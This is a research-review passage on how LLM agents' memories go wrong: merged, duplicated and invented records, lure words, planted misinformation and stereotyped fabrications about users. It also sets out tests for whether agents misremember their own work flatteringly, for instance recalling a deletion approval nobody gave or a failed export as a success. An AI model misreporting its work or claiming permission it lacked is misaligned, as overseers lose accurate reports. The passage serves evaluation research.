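Mergers also occur in the ordinary task of tracking shared expenses. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) sent an agent messages about who had paid for what, mixed with unrelated messages. The agent kept notes in text files. The researchers cleared the conversation after every message, so the agent had only those notes to work from when it calculated who owed how much to whom. They then used another model to help examine the notes of an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and checked the errors by hand.

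| In the messages | In the agent's notes | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Alice paid €45 for the museum. Much later, Bob paid €48 for museum entry | Alice paid €48 for museum entry | Merged episodes |
| Bob paid €18 for drinks | Bob paid €18 for drinks, and €18 for beers at the pub | One event recorded as two |
| Nobody mentioned a sandwich, and Alice made no €15 payment | Alice paid €15 for Bob's sandwich | Invented event |

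The agent handled the vast majority of messages correctly, but a single bad row usually makes the final settlement wrong. On the longest tasks, agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro got 16% of the settlements right, and those running on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got none. Even an agent that scored zero may have kept mostly accurate notes. The score also doesn't distinguish inventions from omissions, because a skipped payment makes the total wrong just as an invented purchase does.

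Shutova and colleagues report that invented records are rare in normal use and more common when an agent makes hundreds of updates in a row, but they give no rate. Each update might become riskier as the notes grow, or a constant small risk might simply add up. Their results for an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro allow a rough check. It got 73% of settlements right after 10 transactions, 67% after 20 and 20% after 50. If every transaction carries the same chance *e* of an error that spoils the total, the share of correct settlements after *n* transactions is

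(1 − *e*)ⁿ

The three results give values for *e* of 3.1%, 2.0% and 3.2%. The risk per transaction seems to have stayed roughly level, although the results come from only 15 scenarios and *e* covers omissions as well as inventions. Even at a constant 3% per transaction, an agent would complete 250 transactions without a mistake only about once in 2,000 attempts.

To measure the rate of invention, evaluators should compare the notes with the messages row by row and report mergers, duplicates and inventions per hundred updates. If a model writes the answer key, its answers need checking, even if it can see the whole conversation. When Shutova and colleagues prepared their answer key, such a model sometimes invented transactions too, so they gave it tools for the calculation and corrected its answers by hand.

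### A missing word that fits the list

A single row can't show that agents tend to invent typical details, even though a sandwich is a typical thing for one friend to buy another. Psychologists test people for this tendency with the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, based on experiments published in 1959 and 1995. People study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream, snore", in which every word relates to sleep but "sleep" is missing. Many later report that "sleep" was on the list. The missing word is called the lure, and in one study people said it had been on the list 70% of the time.

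de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the task to six open models. Each model read 12 lists in one message and then answered 168 questions about whether a word had been on any of them. Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4.1 with eight lists.

Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested a search system of the kind many agents use to find stored entries. Its embedding model turns each text into a long row of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar rows. The system compares two rows by the angle between them and gives identical texts a similarity of 1. Ray Barman and colleagues counted a word as remembered if its similarity passed a threshold, which they set so that the system rejected every unrelated word.

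| What was tested | Other new words accepted (%) | Lures accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2, 72B | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 0 | 58.3 |

The small Qwen model accepted nearly a third of the lures, but it accepted other new words just as often (middle column), so it did not show the human tendency to accept lures more often than other new words. The small Gemma model did show this tendency. GPT-4.1 showed it slightly at most, on a test with only one lure per list. The three larger open models rejected nearly all the words they had not read.

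The fame of the classic lists may have helped the larger models. In trial runs for *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the words missing from those lists, so Zou wrote new ones. The model never accepted a lure from the new lists either, even after it had rewritten its notes overnight. Zou's explanation is that the agent can't read back a word that never entered its memory. But the notes had room for a lot of detail. A memory writer with less space might shorten a list to "words about sleep", which would put the lure, "sleep", into memory.

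Models and search systems differ because a model with the list in its context window can check whether the word "sleep" is there, while the search system has only positions in a space of meanings. In that space, "sleep" lies in the middle of the cluster that "bed", "rest" and "dream" form, so any threshold loose enough to admit most of the cluster is likely to admit the lure too. The 58.3% figure is close to the human figure of about 55% that Ray Barman and colleagues cite, but the match means little because another threshold would give another number. However, the system accepted lures more readily than unrelated words across a wide range of thresholds.

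Matching exact words would expose the lure, but an agent can seldom rely on that alone because a question about the past rarely repeats the wording of the entry that answers it. A search for "Did Maya approve the deletion?" will return entries about approvals and deletions whether or not she approved anything. The model that reads them can still reject them, though it sometimes treats a related entry as proof, as in the earlier blood type example. When a component uses similarity alone to decide whether two entries describe the same event, no model reads the entries to correct its mistakes, so it could easily merge two separate failed exports.

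For an agent, the equivalent of a word list is a routine with one usual step left out. The examiner could describe a software release with testing, review and an announcement, without mentioning a backup, and later ask whether anyone made one. The examiner should also ask about an unusual step that the description left out, such as moving the server to another building. Otherwise, an agent that says yes to everything could be mistaken for one that falsely remembers typical steps.

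### Plausible details that somebody planted

Unlike the word-list task, where the model has to supply the false detail itself, Zou's main experiment planted false details to test whether an agent would keep them out of its memory. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, built from LongMemEval, and rewrote its text memory each night from that day's transcript. Before each rewrite, Zou altered up to 40% of the messages. In some runs, Zou inserted plausible wrong details, some of them taken from other messages, or replaced messages with ones the same speaker had sent on an earlier day. In other runs, Zou replaced text with passages or stray words from *Moby-Dick*.

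With clean transcripts, the agent answered 76% of the questions correctly after the tenth night. With 40% of the messages altered, it answered 60% correctly when the false details were plausible and 76% when the intrusions came from *Moby-Dick*. The two kinds of damage affected the messages containing the answers about equally often. When at least one message with the right answer had survived, the agent answered 79% of the questions correctly in the *Moby-Dick* runs but only 40% in the runs with plausible details, so it often chose a false detail in one message over the true one in another. Zou inspected the agent's memory in one run of each kind and found 112 notes marking text as corrupted in the *Moby-Dick* run and one in the run with plausible details.

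Plausibility may not explain the whole difference. "The network connection was lost" is a rival answer to the question of why an export failed, while a passage about whaling contains none. To separate the effect of plausibility from that of having a rival answer, an experiment would also need planted answers that are specific but absurd, such as an export that failed because a whale sat on the server. Zou's results show that the memory writer let plausible falsehoods through, but not that it preferred typical details to true ones. They also combine invented details with real ones moved between messages, so they give no separate figure for mergers. A researcher with a record of the planted values could count how many of the wrong answers repeat them.

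Zou's agent had no warning that anyone might plant details, and nothing marked the altered messages as less reliable than the rest. In real histories, the source of a detail often gives some indication of its reliability. Ding and Wu (2026) included such sources in their misinformation tests in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*. They modelled the tests on Elizabeth Loftus's experiments, which found that a misleading detail supplied after an event could change what eyewitnesses reported about it. In each of the 14 histories, the system learns a fact and later meets a conflicting value. It should, for instance, accept the new value if a user corrects the record, and reject it if it comes from a rumour, an outdated tool result or a false statement by the assistant.

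Of six memory systems, A-MEM did best on these tests, with 85.7% of its answers correct, and Mem0 did worst, with 46.4%. A model that read the complete history scored 91.1%. A low misinformation score is mostly a sign of a weak memory, and doesn't show that Mem0 accepts false information more readily than the other systems. Mem0 often failed to take in true information as well. Across all of Ding and Wu's tests, it answered only 28.6% of questions correctly in histories where it should have accepted an update. The systems' scores on the four types of test also rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.93. The share of false values that a system later reports as current would be a better measure of how readily it accepts false information.

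Ding and Wu manually checked questions about sources and separated cases where the retrieved memory contained the source but the reading model missed it from cases where the source was gone. A system that has lost the source of a claim can't discount it as a rumour. For each system, the reading model missed the source 6 to 9 times. The source was gone once for Cognee, twice for A-MEM and 20 times for Mem0.

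### Do invented facts about users follow stereotypes?

The most direct evidence on plausibility bias, the drift of errors toward what is typical, comes from the MirageBench benchmark in *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026). The benchmark has profiles of 150 imaginary users. Fifty fit common stereotypes (such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga), fifty defy them (such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting), and fifty are neutral. Twelve models each received three facts about a user and then did six tasks, which included choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7 broke the replies into 143,616 claims and compared each with the three facts. It labelled an unsupported claim a stereotype if the claim was based on a group the user belonged to, and fabricated if it had no basis.

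| Users | Stereotypes (% of claims) | Fabrications (% of claims) | All unsupported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7 | 32.1 | 44.8 |
| Neutral | 12.0 | 31.8 | 43.9 |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6 | 29.4 | 37.0 |

The models' rate of unsupported claims was 7.8 percentage points higher for stereotypical users than for counter-stereotypical ones. All 12 models showed a gap in the same direction, from 4.0 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the invented details were unrelated to what is typical, there would be no obvious reason for such a gap.

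However, the neutral users are within a point of the stereotypical ones, so stereotypical facts did little to encourage invention. Unusual facts seem to have reduced it. One of the counter-stereotypical users, a kindergarten teacher, tells the model about knitting a scarf and lifting 500 pounds. Facts like these may give the model more to write about, so it invents less.

The share of stereotypes probably understates how far the models relied on typical details. Fabrications outnumber stereotypes by about three to one, but many of the fabrications could also be typical of homes or letters. One model gave a user's home warm lighting, comfortable seating and a few plants, which counts as fabrication because nothing in the facts supports it, yet the description would fit a great many homes. Letters of recommendation praised the user's leadership because such letters usually do.

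The judging looks sound enough for the comparison. In 95% of 400 cases, a human annotator agreed with the judge on whether a claim was supported. The judge had access to each user's full profile but was instructed to ignore it when choosing a label. If the profile did affect the labels, the judge probably didn't count stereotypes that happened to be true as errors, which would shrink the gap between the groups.

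A greater weakness is that most of the experiment tests imagination. The models don't need to remember anything beyond three facts in plain view, and a user who asks what the model thinks their home looks like is inviting it to make something up. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could reasonably infer from the facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. A question that tests memory would be "What have I told you about my home?", but MirageBench doesn't include it.

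A small trial with two users shows how such guesses can become memories. The models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation and were told to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them. By the end, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes per user. One was an "urban professional lifestyle", which it kept even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Two users are too few to show how often this happens or whether the stored guesses tend toward typical details.

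MirageBench is therefore fairly good evidence that models invent less about people who seem unusual, but weak evidence that agents' memories drift toward the typical. Its counter-stereotypical users are still the right starting point for a better test, because typical guesses about users who fit the stereotype are often correct and so don't show up as errors. With the powerlifting teacher, an examiner can compare each false memory with the true detail and record which is more typical.

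## How to test whether memory errors lean one way

Comparing false memories with what usually happens tests for only one kind of lean. Suppose an agent wrongly remembers that last night's export succeeded. Exports usually do succeed, the agent may have predicted that this one would, and a success makes the agent look good. Any of these could explain the error, and it could also be chance. Telling the explanations apart takes many errors, from histories in which the typical outcome, the predicted outcome and the flattering outcome are not all the same.

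### Four hypotheses

Random errors lean one way only if the history leaves more room for error in that direction. Plausibility bias shifts errors toward what is typical, and self-consistency bias shifts them toward what the agent said or decided earlier. Self-favouring bias shifts them toward a past in which the agent was more successful, more certain or better authorised than it was.

Numbers are useful for this test because a wrong number can be too high or too low. Suppose an export copied 60 of 100 files. The examiner varies the agent's earlier forecast, making it 40 in some histories and 80 in others. The examiner also varies the description of the server so that such an export would usually copy either 40 or 80 files. To check that the description has this effect, the examiner asks the same model to guess the result without seeing the log.

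| Agent's forecast | Usual result | Plausibility bias | Self-consistency bias | Self-favouring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | Too low | Too low | Too high |
| 40 | 80 | Too high | Too low | Too high |
| 80 | 40 | Too low | Too high | Too high |

If the errors are random, they won't lean consistently in one direction in any row. When the forecast and the usual result are both 40, only a self-favouring bias would consistently make the agent remember too many files. The other two rows isolate the self-consistency and plausibility biases in the same way. An agent can have several of these biases at once, and they can cancel out, so an average error near zero across all the histories doesn't show that the errors are random.

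A high error rate doesn't show whether an agent's memory errors lean one way. An agent that makes 200 flattering errors and 200 unflattering ones in 1,000 answers has a very poor memory, but its errors are evenly split. An agent that makes only 20 errors, 18 of them flattering, has a far better memory, but a user who relies on it to report its own failures has more reason to worry about the errors it does make.

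In many histories, even an unbiased agent would also make more errors in one direction than the other. If it misremembers the outcome of a failed export, it can only remember a success. An agent that mixed up outcomes at random in a history with 65 failed exports and 35 successful ones would therefore make flattering errors about 65% of the time it erred. The examiner should include as many successes as failures, and as many approvals as refusals.

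A memory store can become biased even when the errors written to it don't lean either way. Suppose a memory writer correctly records 50 successes and 50 failures, and later clean-ups keep 90% of the successes but only 60% of the failures. The store then holds 45 successes and 30 failures, so an agent that estimates its success rate from the store will get 60%, although no entry is false. If the search then returns 80% of the remaining successes and 60% of the remaining failures, the model receives 36 successes and 18 failures, or two to one. The same clean-ups would keep nine of ten flattering false entries but only six of ten unflattering ones. The examiner can count entries at each step, using the saved copies described earlier, to find out whether the writing, the clean-up or the search introduced the lean.

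### How people remember their own choices

Psychologists have studied a similar lean in people, called choice-supportive misremembering. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson had students choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates. Every option had good and bad features; one roommate was good at resolving conflicts but often passed out drunk at parties. Between 5 and 45 minutes later, the students saw a list of features, some of them new, and said which option each had belonged to, if either.

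For options A and B, let *P* be the share of the good features that a student assigned to an option, and *N* the share of the bad ones. The student's memory then favours A by

(*P*ᴀ + *N*ʙ) − (*N*ᴀ + *P*ʙ)

The researchers measured how many standard deviations each score was above or below the average for all students, and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. Subtracting the average matters because if everyone remembers A favourably, including those who rejected it, the lean comes from A and not from choosing it. After this correction, memories still favoured the chosen option by 0.22 to 0.44 standard deviations in the five groups tested. In three of the groups, the lean also appeared for the new features. Students can't have paid special attention to those while choosing, so at least part of the lean arose when they tried to remember.

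In *Choice-supportive source monitoring*, Mather and Johnson (2000) found the same lean in people aged 64 to 83, whether they had reviewed their feelings about the decision, reviewed its details or done something unrelated.

It is still possible that people choose an option because its good features stick in their minds, and later remember those features for the same reason. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, tested this by separating what people had chosen from what they believed they had chosen. A week after the choice, the researchers "reminded" participants which options they had picked, but for two of the four choices analysed the reminder was false. The 48 participants who accepted the reminders favoured the falsely assigned option by 0.50 standard deviations and the truly chosen one by 0.47. That difference is well within chance, so believing they had chosen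 an option was enough to make them remember it more favourably. Participants also rated the flattering memories as more vivid, including memories of features they had never seen, so vividness would not have exposed the errors.

A belief about ownership doesn't always have this effect. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review by Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), describes experiments in which someone else assigned the option. People remembered an assigned option more favorably only if they thought it had been picked in their best interest. This suggests that they infer, perhaps without noticing, that a deliberate choice was probably a good one. The same inference could make an agent remember any competent agent's work too favorably, so a test needs to compare its memories of its own work with its memories of someone else's.

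Lind and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of error: attributing a real feature to the wrong option, distorting a fact, inventing a feature and selectively forgetting one. They consider the evidence solid only for the first kind, and only when people judge features from a list. A test of agents should therefore count these errors separately and use open questions as well as lists of options.

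### The same log under two names

Giving an agent a false belief about whose work it is remembering is easy, because the examiner only has to change the label.

1. Let the agent work through many short histories, and keep the full transcripts.
2. Make two copies of each transcript. Head one "Log of your earlier session" and the other "Log of another agent's session", and call the agent "the agent" throughout both.
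3. Give each copy to a fresh instance of the agent, let it write its memory store, and later ask both instances the same questions.
4. Check the answers against the transcript and collect the errors.
5. Replace "I" and "the other agent" in the answers with "the agent", and shuffle them so that the coders can't tell which condition an answer came from.
6. Show the coders the true version and the remembered version without saying which is which, and ask which of them makes the agent look better, if either does.

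The last step is to label each error as more favourable to the agent than the truth, less favourable, or neutral. Here are some examples from Maya's exports.

| What happened | What the agent remembers | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved the deletion | Maya approved it | More favourable (permission) |
| The agent guessed that old backups had filled the disk | The agent confirmed it | More favourable (certainty) |
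| The export ran after the April fix | The export still failed after the fix | Less favourable (success) |
| The export stopped at 02:14 | The export stopped at 02:41 | Neutral |

Coders should mark success, certainty and permission separately, because one error can affect them in opposite ways. At least two coders should mark each error, and the examiner should report how often they agree. Mather and colleagues settled such questions before their experiment by asking 22 people whether each feature was good or bad, and on average 21 of them agreed.

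Only the difference between the two conditions shows the effect of labelling the history as the agent's own. Everything else that might produce flattering errors, such as a history full of failures or a habit of expecting success, is the same under both labels. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this kind of relabelling to study whether models stick to an answer. Their task did not test memory, but it shows that a label alone can change a model's behaviour, since the effect of seeing an earlier answer disappeared when the model was told that another model had given it.

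Both logs have to be plain documents, since a transcript in the chat format would mark the agent's words as its own regardless of the heading. But an agent may not treat a document as its own past, and the test will then miss a lean that occurs in ordinary use. An agent might also recognise its own style under the other agent's name. Adding transcripts by a different model, again under both headings, would show whether the effect depends on the label or on who did the work.

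Changing the label before the agent writes its memories, as in the steps above, tests the whole process from writing to answering. To test answering alone, the examiner can give both instances an identical finished memory store and change only its label. A difference between the two conditions could mean that the agent is kind to itself or that it is harsh on others. A third label that doesn't identify the agent ("Log of an agent's session") would help to settle which.

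### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. After setting aside the neutral errors, the examiner has 200 errors in each condition. The errors favourable to the agent number 130 (65%) in the "own log" condition and 118 (59%) in the "other's log" condition.

To compare *k* favourable errors out of *n* with an even split, the examiner calculates

*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) / (½√*n*)

*z* is the number of standard errors from an even split, and chance alone puts it above 2 or below −2 in only about 1 test in 20. For the agent's own log, *z* = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. If the histories gave equal room for both kinds of error, chance alone would very rarely produce a lean this large. But *z* for the other agent's log is about 2.5, so those errors lean too.

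To compare the two conditions, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two shares and *p* the share for all 400 errors together, which is 0.62. Then

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(2/*n*)] = 0.06/0.0485, or about 1.2

The agent's memory errors lean favourable by 15 percentage points over an even split when the log is its own, and by 9 points when the log belongs to someone else. The 6-point gap could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to +15.5 points, so whose log it is might matter a great deal or not at all. The examiner has found a lean toward favourable memories but no proof that it depends on the log being the agent's own.

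Checking only whether each condition passes the test by itself would be a mistake. If the second count had been 112, its *z* would have been 1.7, and a careless analyst might have concluded that the agent misremembers only its own past in a flattering way. But the difference between 130 and 112 gives a *z* of only 1.8, which is too small to show that the two conditions differ.

If the true gap is six points, how many errors would it take to find it? For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, the number per condition is roughly

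*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With 0.65 and 0.59, this comes to about 1,020 errors in each condition, five times as many as in the example. An agent that makes one signed error in every ten answers would need to answer about 10,200 questions under each label.

The examiner can reduce this number by comparing the two instances question by question, since both answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between the two scores on each question and then averaging the differences, which removes the noise from some questions being harder than others. For memory errors, each answer can score +1 if it is wrong in the agent's favour, −1 if it is wrong the other way, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the 200 errors per condition came from 1,000 questions. The average scores are then 0.060 and 0.036,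 and *z* is again 1.2 if the two sets are treated as unrelated. If the scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the paired comparison gives a *z* of 1.7, and the examiner needs only about half as many questions. This scoring also accounts for how many errors the agent makes under each label, which the percentages ignore.

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, so an examiner who wants to say that an agent doesn't favour itself should decide in advance what gap would be too small to matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses tests of this kind, and also compares two samples of the same model, where the true difference is zero. For memory errors, the examiner would run the "own log" condition twice. If the two runs often appear to differ, the calculation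 is underestimating the noise.

### What can fake or hide a lean

The calculations so far assume that every error is independent, but errors from the same store often aren't. If a store falsely records that Maya approved the deletion, that entry can produce ten wrong answers. Suppose the 200 errors come from 20 stores with ten errors each, and the signs of errors within a store have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, and the *z* of 4.2 falls to 2.2. With stronger correlation, the lean could become indistinguishable from chance. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error. Resampling whole histories, as in the attribution test, accounts for this correlation, and Chandrahas (2026) offers free software for it in *evalci*.

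Separate tests of success, certainty and permission on six models would make 18 tests. If none of the models had any bias and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60%. In a ranking of nine language models, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were no longer statistically significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons. The examiner should choose the main comparison before seeing the data and correct the others for multiple testing.

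A lenient judge can create or hide a lean, because the coders never see the errors it accepts. Suppose an agent makes 100 favourable errors and 100 unfavourable ones. A judge that accepts success stories more readily might miss 40 favourable errors and 10 unfavourable ones. The coders would then receive 60 favourable errors and 90 unfavourable ones, and conclude that the agent's errors lean unfavourable. A judge that doesn't know the condition should make this mistake about equally often in both conditions, but the examiner still needs to test the judge on planted errors of both kinds.

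A faulty answer key has a similar effect. If the key wrongly says that an export failed, an agent that correctly remembers the success is marked as making a favourable error. The more accurate the agent, the larger the share of its recorded errors that are false. Penfield Labs found that 6.4% of the answers in LoCoMo's key were wrong. At that rate, an agent that made 30 real errors in 1,000 answers could be marked as making about twice as many false ones. The procedure therefore checks answers against the transcript, and coders should be able to reject a supposed error.

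An agent may also prefer one answer, such as "yes". If "yes" is always the flattering answer, as in "Did Maya approve the deletion?", the agent will seem to favour itself. Half the questions should therefore make "no" the flattering answer, as in "Was the agent still waiting for approval?" Similarly, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues found in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* that GPT models tended to attribute both good and bad features to the option they had chosen. If the questions had covered only good features, this would have looked like a bias towards flattering their own choice.

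An agent that reports its successes but declines to answer questions about its failures makes no false statements, so a count of errors will miss this lean. The examiner should also compare how often the agent declines to answer about true successes and true failures, again under both labels.

### Adapting LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Using the histories in LoCoMo and LongMemEval could save the examiner some work. LoCoMo's conversations are between two friends, so the examiner could tell the model that it is Caroline in one condition and Melanie in the other. Melanie ran a charity race, so the examiner could ask the trap question "Which cause did Caroline run for?" in both conditions. If the model credits the race to Caroline more often when it is playing Caroline, it is claiming someone else's good deed. The examiner would also need to ask about embarrassing deeds, because a model that claims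 those just as readily tends to attribute deeds to its own character whether or not they are flattering.

LoCoMo has only ten conversations, too few for a reliable margin of error no matter how many questions the examiner asks about each. Playing a character may also differ from remembering one's own work. In Henkel and Mather's experiment, a false belief about the past had as much effect as a true one, but the experiment tested people, not AI agents.

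In LongMemEval, the examiner could label the history as either the agent's own earlier chats with the user or another assistant's. Most of what the assistant says in these histories has no reported outcome, so remembering the wrong restaurant makes it look neither better nor worse. To fix this, the examiner could add a short session in which the user reports that the dinner at Roscioli was excellent in half the histories and dreadful in the other half, then later ask how the recommendation turned out. Each question has its own history, which avoids LoCoMo's main statistical problem, but only 56 questions concern what the assistant said. At ten errors per hundred answers, those questions would produce only five or six errors under each label, so the examiner would have to write many more questions.

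Neither set contains actions, tool results or requests for permission, so testing whether an agent remembers approvals that nobody gave requires new sessions. In these, the agent asks to do something and the user agrees, refuses or puts off the decision. The agent under test should write its own side of each session. This makes the sessions harder to build, because a user's prepared reply may not fit what the agent has just said, and a simulated user that can respond to the agent will not produce the same history twice. The examiner can run each session once and then freeze the transcript, so that both labelled copies contain the same events.

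## Do errors favour what the agent has already said?

Some agents write themselves a note after each failed attempt at a task and read their notes before trying again. This method, called Reflexion, helps only if the notes are right about what went wrong. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined the logs of a Reflexion agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In one task the agent, running on gpt-3.5-turbo, had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. It failed, and all 14 of its notes on the task were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulation had repeated the correct instructions at the start of every attempt.

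### An agent that kept misremembering its task

To find such cases automatically, Dixit and colleagues measured how often an agent's notes repeat earlier ones. They call the measure the Reflection Repetition Rate:

RRR = (notes after the first that nearly copy an earlier note) / (all notes after the first)

Two notes count as near copies if a text-comparison program rates their similarity at 0.85 or more out of 1. If an agent writes ten notes and six of the last nine nearly copy an earlier one, the near-copy rate is 6/9, or 0.67. Dixit and colleagues call the agent's memory frozen when this rate is 0.5 or above.

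The agent needed at least one note in 50 of the 134 tasks, and its notes stopped changing in 16 of those. None of the 121 notes from these 16 tasks named the object that the agent was supposed to handle. The agent took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve them, compared with 1.5 for tasks in which its notes kept changing. Part of that difference comes from the measure itself, because an agent that fails more often writes more notes, and each new note has more earlier notes that it could match.

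The rate also can't show whether a note is false, because it measures only repetition. When a newer model, gpt-4o-mini, tried the same 16 tasks, all 142 of its notes named the right object, yet its average rate was 0.53, compared with 0.64 for the older model. Anyone who uses the rate to find suspicious notes still has to check them against the task.

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks with the memory wiped before every attempt. The agent solved two of them at the first try, although they had taken seven and eight attempts with the notes. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other 14, and the researchers conclude that those tasks were too hard for the model. But in their own results, the original agent had solved ten of those 14 in two to nine attempts, with the false notes in its memory. By the same comparison, the notes did harm in two tasks and helped in ten. The paper also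 counts none of the 16 as solved with the notes, which doesn't fit its average of 7.6 attempts to solve them. The old and new runs may have differed in some other way, such as the version of the model, which would make the two apparent cases of harm uncertain too.

One change to the method did produce much better notes. A program extracted the failed actions from the log and listed them for the agent before it wrote its next note. They then named the right object in 134 of 156 cases, the repetition rate fell to 0.10, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. But the new prompt also restated the task near the top, so the agent may have written "mug" because it had just read the word again.

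The frozen notes look like self-consistency bias, but simple copying could also produce them. The earlier notes are in the context window when the agent writes the next one, and a language model tends to continue a text the way it began. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect on long, repetitive tasks: a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes while they remain in its context. Gemma 3 12B did better when the researchers kept only its most recent turns in context, and telling models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises such experiments and reports that larger models are no less prone to the effect, but that it disappears when a model reasons before it answers.

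If copying causes the errors, an agent should be as likely to repeat a false note written by another agent as one it wrote itself. It should repeat its own false notes more often if the cause is a tendency to stay consistent with what it has already said. Dixit and colleagues did not vary whose notes the agent read.

### Does it matter whose answer it was?

Kumaran and colleagues varied whether a model could see its earlier answer, using factual questions rather than notes about the past. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, and later asked for its final answer. In between, they showed it advice from a fictional second model, along with that model's stated accuracy. Because the second model was fictional, the researchers could make it agree, disagree or offer nothing. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half "xx"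 replaced it.

| Experiment | Changed its answer when the first answer was hidden (%) | Changed its answer when the first answer was visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5 | 13.1 |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3 | 33.2 |

In the first experiment, Gemma changed its answer less than half as often when it could see that answer. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. The invented cities test whether this happens only because a model trusts what is in its context more than what it recalls from training. The effect was about the same size when all the latitudes were in the context too.

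In the last row, seeing the first answer made no measurable difference when Gemma believed it came from another model. Copying from the context can't easily explain why the believed source mattered, because the answer was in the context in both cases.

Another experiment tested whether Gemma simply copies its earlier answer. Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it can do without mistakes, and in some runs the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own. A model that only copied would have kept both kinds equally often. Gemma still kept about a quarter of the planted errors, although misleading advice may account for some of those.

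Kumaran and colleagues discuss two possible reasons why ownership matters. A model may favour consistency for its own sake, or it may treat its earlier answer as a sign that it had good grounds at the time. Either way, seeing its own answer biased Gemma's confidence. Without advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden, but about 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible, although the answer added no new information.

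A model can also recognise its own words by their position in the chat, without being told who wrote them. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model is asked for the sum of 1 and 1. It corrects the answer "3" when that answer appears in the user's message, but not when it appears in the model's own turn. Models sometimes recover from errors in their own reasoning, but they often build on them. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. Llama 3.3 70B still reached the right answer in 43% to 46% of cases, compared with 96% without the inserted errors. The much smaller Command R7B did so in 9% to 11% of cases, compared with 88%.

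Another experiment tested whether it matters that a model has apparently chosen what to write, when it is the author either way. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then gave its "true attitude", with an instruction to ignore the essay. Its attitude moved toward what it had written, and moved further when the researchers had told it that it could choose which side to take. An essay was in the context in both cases, so its presence alone doesn't explain the difference. People similarly favour an option more when they believe they picked it. However, GPT-4o may have written more forceful essays when it was offered a choice, which could also explain the larger shift.

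In all of these experiments, the model gives an answer or an opinion rather than recalling an event. They make it plausible that an agent's memory leans toward its earlier statements, and they show that the label on those statements matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also reports that models grade their own work more generously than identical work credited to others. The paired logs described earlier would measure whether the same label changes what an agent reports about last month's export.

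### False claims that survive rewriting

Many agents keep a running summary and rewrite it after each step, using the old summary and the latest observation. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) defines self-consistency bias here as a false claim in the old summary surviving into the new one. This is narrower than a general tendency for errors to favour what the agent has already said, because it excludes new errors that fit an old statement.

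The example comes from one run of a small agent in a simulated house. The agent's summary placed it in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The rewritten summary corrected the room but still described the pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent observed the empty pot repeatedly over the following steps, but the false claim remained through several more rewrites, became vague, and then disappeared without being corrected. Meanwhile, the summary again gave the wrong location for the agent.

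Choi and colleagues picked this single run after the fact, so it can show that a false claim may outlast clear evidence against it, but not how often this happens. It is also doubtful evidence that the agent favours its earlier statements, because the same rewrite corrected one false claim and kept the other. An agent that simply overlooked the pot would have produced the same result. A better test would put the same false claim into many summaries, presenting it as the agent's own observation in half of them and as someone else's report in the rest, and count how many of each survive.

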